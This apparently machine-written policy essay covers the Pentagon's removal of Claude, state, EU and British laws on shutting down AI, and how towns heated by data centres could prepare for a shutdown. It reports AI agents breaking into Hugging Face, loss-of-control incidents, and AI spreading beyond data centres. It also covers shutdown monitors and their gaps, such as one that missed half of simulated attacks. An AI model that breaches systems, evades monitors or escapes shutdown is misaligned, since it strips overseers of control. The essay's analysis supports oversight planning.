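| Early ruling | Sided with Anthropic, 26 March | Refused to suspend the label, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Label and wider ban unlawful, 27 August | Label lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

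In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, but she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) treats this distinction as central to the ruling. Anthropic won protection for its other business, but the Pentagon could keep removing Claude.

The Washington court declined to interfere in April partly because the country was at war. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. They treated the importance of AI as a reason to let the Pentagon decide for itself, even if it chose to give up a model it was using in the war.

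Their September ruling relied on a broad reading of the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority thought a supplier could pose a risk by changing how its product worked, even with good intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered only deceptive or subversive acts, and that a company openly enforcing its terms was being neither deceptive nor subversive. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

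On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar pro-government rulings three times since 2018. At the start of December 2026, the label under the 2018 law still stood, and the Pentagon was working without Claude.

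### Did the Pentagon keep using a system it feared?

If the Pentagon really considered Claude a threat to national security, its decision to keep using the model through months of war is good evidence that dependence can make officials tolerate a danger. If the threat was a pretext, the case is much weaker evidence about dangerous systems.

Lin did not believe the government was afraid. Hegseth had proposed treating Claude as essential a few days before he banned it, and the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after the ban. Even in August, the government was discussing the use of Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, for sensitive work. The Washington court, however, found that the Pentagon had ample support for its concern.

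Even by the Pentagon's account, the danger was not urgent. Michael worried that Anthropic might alter a later version of Claude or make it stop working. He grew more concerned after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, although Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. The installed version was less of a concern, so the Pentagon could reasonably keep it for a few months while it found a replacement.

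The Pentagon's dependence on Claude was also part of its reason for removing the model. It feared that a company it could not control might take away a system it needed. A town might have the same fear about an AI company that owned its only source of heat, and look for another supplier before anything went wrong.

Anthropic could not have switched off the Pentagon's copy of Claude. Lin found it undisputed that the company had no access to its models once they were inside a national security system. Its restrictions existed only in the contract, and it could not directly see how the military used the model. The Washington judges answered that Anthropic still shaped each new version, and that the Pentagon could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". But if Anthropic had discovered that the installed version was dangerous, it would have had to ask the Pentagon to shut it down.

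### When a rival model counts as backup

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone within hours of a government order. The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude, although its leaders wanted to stop and Anthropic had offered to help. Anthropic controlled access to the models it withdrew, and its customers had to cope with the consequences. The Pentagon was itself a customer, and chose to keep Claude working until it had a replacement.

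A good rival model may therefore not be ready to serve as a backup. Anthropic's own clearance for top secret work had taken 18 months of vetting. A new supplier might need similar approval, and engineers would still have to connect its model to each system and check that it worked. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, by contrast, expected minimal disruption from the ban because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models, according to Defense News.

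Michael drew the same lesson, saying it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". It now uses several, so it should be able to drop any one of them more quickly. Having several would not help much if officials had to stop them all at once, for example because they shared a flaw. The Pentagon may also be growing more dependent on AI in general. One official told Vincent that staff could no longer bring in work unless they had run it through AI at least once.

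## Laws and emergency plans for switching AI off

The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, partly because it had relied on a single model. A law could make companies and public bodies prepare for losing a model they depend on. California's governor vetoed such a bill in 2024, and the state laws that followed require less. The lawmakers who wrote them don't seem to have considered towns heated by servers.

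### California's disruption clause

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the vetoed bill SB 1047, would have required developers to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training any AI model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and all copies and modified versions that the developer controlled, wherever they ran, but not copies that others controlled. This was a model shutdown, so it would not have cut off a town's server heat. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model, which is closer to a computing shutdown.

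Another clause required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It did not specify how much weight to give this risk or how long the risk could justify waiting. Infrastructure counted as critical if losing it would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety in the state. A hospital network that ran on the model would probably have qualified, but one small town's heating might not have.

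A careful developer could have responded to the clause by listing the hospitals and utilities that relied on its model, agreeing a fallback with each, and deciding in what order to cut them off. The bill encouraged such planning by requiring developers to describe in detail the conditions for a full shutdown, review that description every year, and show it to the attorney general on request. But the duty to consider disruption arose only "when enacting" a shutdown, when there might be little time to arrange a fallback for a hospital. This wording made it too easy for a reluctant developer to wait for the emergency and then ask for a week to study the disruption. A better clause would require the study before training starts, and would let disruption affect how a developer stops a model but not whether it does.

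Sometimes the reluctant developer would have a point. SB 1047 counted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as a critical harm if they caused at least $500 million of damage. Suppose an official fears exactly that much damage and can prevent it only by stopping servers that heat the invented town of 10,000 homes. Closing the site is worth the cost if the probability of the attack is above this level:

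Break-even probability = cost of lost service ÷ damage avoided

With reserve boilers for only 60% of the homes, the closure cost $72 million and the break-even probability was 14.4%. If mobile boilers arrived within 10 days, these fell to $8 million and 1.6%. With boilers for every home, the cost was $2.7 million and the break-even probability was 0.5%. An official who estimated the probability of danger at 5% should therefore wait in the first case and close the site in the other two. All three thresholds would be far lower for a danger that could kill many people.

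Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Another California State Assembly analysis quotes him agreeing that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill applied to models based on their size and cost rather than on how people used them.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, still requires large developers to publish a plan explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The law dropped the disruption clause and the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, both due to take effect at the start of 2027, also rely on published plans and incident reports, and Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028. Although incident reports do not themselves stop anything, such laws make closure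 slightly easier because officials hear about problems sooner.

### Montana, the European Union and Britain

The Montana Legislature first considered a bill with a stricter rule for AI that controls critical infrastructure. Operators would have had to be able to return a facility to human control "within a reasonable amount of time" and to test a way of running it without the AI. The bill included a disruption clause much like California's, but switching off the AI would have caused less disruption because operators would have had a tested fallback.

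Legislators then removed all of this. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires only that the operator develop a reasonable risk management policy after the AI is in use. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) notes that 22 kinds of facility count as critical, including power plants and water systems, but that the policy is required only where the AI makes consequential decisions.

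The rest of the act makes closure harder. If a state or local restriction on lawful computing infringes people's rights to property and free expression, the government must show that the restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. This test is called strict scrutiny, and MultiState says it is very difficult for a government to pass. The owner of a closed data centre could argue that stopping one model would have been enough. The first draft listed the ability to shut down AI in critical facilities as a compelling interest, but legislators also removed that. The remaining list only gives examples, so an emergency should still qualify. The act does not bind the federal government. The test might help a town that the site heats, because an order that exempted the boilers would be easier to defend than one that closed the whole site.

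Few states have followed Montana so far. New Hampshire considered a similar bill in 2026, but it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a stop function for high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The people overseeing such a system must be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. For a heating network, that presumably means the pumps keep running under manual control. This makes it easier to remove AI from the network without losing the heat, but the rule does not cover a chatbot whose servers supply heat to the network. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027.

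The act also lets the Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. That makes it easier to shut down a model, although one withdrawn from the market may still run on the developer's own servers.

Britain's 2024 decision to class data centres as critical national infrastructure did not give anyone the power to close them. It may make closure slightly harder, because an owner could cite it in court, much as a Texas owner could cite being on a critical-load list. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan told a committee in February that a later bill would add duties by extending Britain's cybersecurity regulations to data centres, according to Hansard (2026), Parliament's official record.

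The Labour MP Alex Sobel wanted that bill to include an off switch. UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) would let the government give a minister power to shut down a whole data centre or only the AI systems in it. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise an important computer system and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The minister could not use the power against an AI that seemed dangerous but had not yet compromised anything. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises.

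The amendment counts large-scale disruption to essential services as a catastrophic risk, but does not require the minister to consider services that the shutdown would interrupt. A minister acting to protect essential services could therefore cut off a town's heating. Leaving out this requirement makes it easier to order a shutdown quickly, but an official who discovers partway through that the town will lose heating may lose time or hesitate to continue.

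In September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, calling them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government opposed the idea, so it is unlikely to become law, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC. In October ministers proposed a milder clause that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, Smith (2026) says in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Inspection would help officials check that a company had stopped a model, so that they could leave the servers running.

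### Minutes to stop, hours to cool

An official with the legal power to close a site also needs to know when to use it. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined situations in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI. They found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They want developers to write procedures for raising the alarm, rehearse them, and prepare rapid and flexible ways to contain an AI. They warn that containment may fail if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. In their main recommendations, they divide the work among developers, safety institutes and government departments, but do not specify who would order a site to close or how its neighbours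 would keep their services.

Delay could also make the eventual shutdown far more disruptive. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it fairly straightforward to shut down an AI confined to data centres, but they are not sure that anyone could stop one that has spread to personal computers. The last resorts they suggest for further research include shutting down parts of the electricity grid. That would stop electric boilers, heat pumps and the pumps that circulate hot water, so a government that delayed a shutdown to keep one town heated might later have to cut off heating across a region. They also want fail-safe mechanisms in power grids, supply chains and stock markets, to limit the damage if AI causes failures to spread.

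OpenAI changed its procedures after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

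Under OpenAI's rule, doubt leads to a pause, whereas production in Groningen and Taranto continued for years while people argued about the danger. But the rule covers training, tests and some internal use, where a mistaken pause delays the company's research and leaves nobody without heat. It is also a company policy, which OpenAI can change.

An emergency shutdown plan can take effect only after monitoring detects a problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and consistently caught only eight. Axios also reports that OpenAI's current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, and that the company eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown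 automatically.

A town can tolerate a pause of 30 minutes, and usually a much longer one, because buildings cool slowly:

Indoor temperature after t hours = outdoor temperature + starting difference × e^(−t/τ)

A building's time constant, τ, measures how well it holds heat. If the heating fails when it is −10°C outside, a house at 21°C with a time constant of 50 hours takes about nine hours to cool to 16°C. A draughty house with a time constant of 25 hours takes a little over four. An official can therefore stop the servers first and investigate afterwards, provided that somebody can start reserve boilers the same day. If there are no reserve boilers, they can't be installed in time under any emergency procedure. Nivos expected to wait about eight months for its pellet plant in Mäntsälä, and Seversk's first reactor closed five years after the deal to replace it.

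### One site, three orders

Suppose a site's own gas plant generates 60 MW of electricity. The servers use 40 MW, a heat pump uses 5 MW, and the town gets the remaining 15 MW. The pump supplies the town with 20 MW of heat. As in Odense, about a quarter of that heat comes from the electricity that drives the pump, and the rest comes from the servers.

| Order | Heat for the town (MW) | Electricity available to the town (MW) |
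|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 |
| Model shutdown, servers do other work | 20 | 15 |
| Computing shutdown | 0 | Up to 60 |
| Computing shutdown, with a 20 MW electric boiler | 20 | Up to 40 |
| Site shutdown | 0 | 0 |

After a model is shut down, five-eighths of the servers could sit idle, because the heat pump uses heat from only 15 of the 40 MW.

Shutting down the servers would leave this heat pump without a heat source. As near Helsinki, an electric boiler could replace the heat, using some of the electricity that the servers no longer use. The boiler would need 15 MW more than the heat pump did. At an illustrative €50 per MWh, the extra electricity would cost €18,000 a day, or €3.60 a day for each of 5,000 homes.

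The servers and the heat pump take three-quarters of the gas plant's output, so the engineers should reduce the load in steps, as with a large site on the Texas grid. A connection to the wider grid could also absorb the surplus power.

Closing the whole site makes sense only if the gas plant is part of the danger, for example because the AI may have gained access to the plant's control software, or if nobody can run the plant safely without the AI company. A regulator could prevent both problems by requiring separate controls and trained staff before the site opens.

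### Preparing the town

Reserve boilers have to cover the coldest day, not the average one:

Backup needed = demand on the coldest day − other heat that works without the site

If the town needs 35 MW on its coldest day and has 15 MW from other boilers, it needs another 20 MW. A cautious council would buy 30 MW, in case a 10 MW boiler failed to start. At an illustrative €100,000 per MW, they would cost €3 million. An AI data centre costs very roughly $50 billion per GW including its chips, so a 40 MW site would cost about $2 billion, and the boilers would add less than 0.2%. Some of the boilers should burn stored fuel and have their own generator, because electric boilers would be useless if the government had to cut grid power.

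Separate ownership also helps because an order for the AI company to stop operating does not apply to boilers and pumps that the heating company owns. The order should still name the equipment that may keep running, so that engineers do not have to guess. The heating company also needs a way to run its network without any AI model, as Montana's first draft would have required for critical facilities.

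A winter drill can test a town's backup boilers without switching off the data centre that heats it. The data centre needs its own cooling for the summer, when nobody wants the heat. On a cold day, the heating company can therefore disconnect its heat pump, release the servers' heat outdoors, and check whether the boilers can heat the town. In the example, this costs about €18,000 in extra electricity. Switching everything off could cost far more. A 40 MW site might earn $10 million per MW a year, or about $1.1 million a day, so its owner would resist a full shutdown for practice. The owner can test the off switch separately, one hall at a time. Britain's proposed emergency exercises would test whether a site could receive and carry out an order. If they included the boilers, they would also show whether the town had enough heat without the site.

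Money agreed in advance should go to the town automatically, since a household cannot wait for a court to decide who pays its heating bill. The owner's losses are harder to deal with. On the figures above, a mistaken two-week closure would cost the owner about $15 million, more than fifty times the town's extra €250,000 for electricity. An owner who fights a closure order may talk about cold homes while worrying mainly about income. A government could promise to compensate the owner only if an independent review found no serious danger. Paying in every case would weaken the owner's reason to avoid danger. Sobel's amendment would let the High Court decide whether to order compensation after officials had intervened at a site.

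### If the work moves elsewhere

These preparations may achieve little if the owner can move the dangerous work to another site. The British government gave this reason for rejecting a kill switch, saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" because people could still develop or misuse the same models abroad. Slashdot also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that switching off access in an emergency "will do little to protect you" from AI built in the United States. Some work can move easily, as Yandex showed when it shifted computing from Mäntsälä to Russia.

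The objection is strong against blocking British users from an American model, but weaker against closing a site while an AI there is attacking something, because interrupting the attack may give its targets time to repair their defences.

A shutdown order can also apply to a model rather than a building. Closing one data centre does not affect copies of the model elsewhere, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to stop every copy they controlled. To enforce an order covering every copy, a government has to know where the chips are. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres, but they consider chips that report their own location to be far from ready. They also suggest concentrating AI computing in a small number of registered sites. This would make the computing easier to control, though a very large site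 could also end up supplying more of a town's heat.

Cheap backup heating is more valuable when a company can move its computing elsewhere, because closing the site may then not end the danger. If closure has only a one in ten chance of ending it, every break-even probability rises tenfold. In the town with too few boilers, the probability rises from 14.4% to 144%, so closing the site to prevent $500 million of damage could never be worth the cost. In the town with boilers for everyone, it rises from 0.5% to about 5%, and an official could still reasonably decide to act. The boilers would be useful even if no official ever ordered a shutdown, because a company that can move its computing to escape a shutdown can also move it for cheaper electricity, and the town would lose the same heat.
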